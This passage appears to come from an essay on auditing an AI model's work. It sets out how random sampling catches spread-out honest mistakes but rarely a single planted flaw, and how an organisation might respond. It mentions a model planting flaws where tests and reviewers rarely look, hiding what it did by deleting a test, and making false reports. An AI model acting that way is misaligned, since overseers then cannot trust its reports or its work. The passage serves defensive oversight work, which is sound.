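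Auditors should search differently for honest mistakes and planted flaws. Honest mistakes are usually spread through the work, so auditors can look for them in a random sample. If 60 of 3,000 commits contain a mistake, a random sample of 150 has about a 95% chance of including at least one, and the number found can be used to estimate the total. If a single commit contains a planted flaw, the same sample has a 5% chance of including it, and the author may have put the flaw where tests and reviewers are least likely to look.

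An organisation doesn't need to settle this question before it starts, because either way it would stop the model, list the model's work and trace who uses that work. It could then read a random sample and search the transcripts for false reports. Ordinary mistakes would justify more testing and a larger sample. If the system had hidden what it did, as in Zhang's example of the deleted test, the organisation should check the work with the greatest reach as if an attacker had written it.
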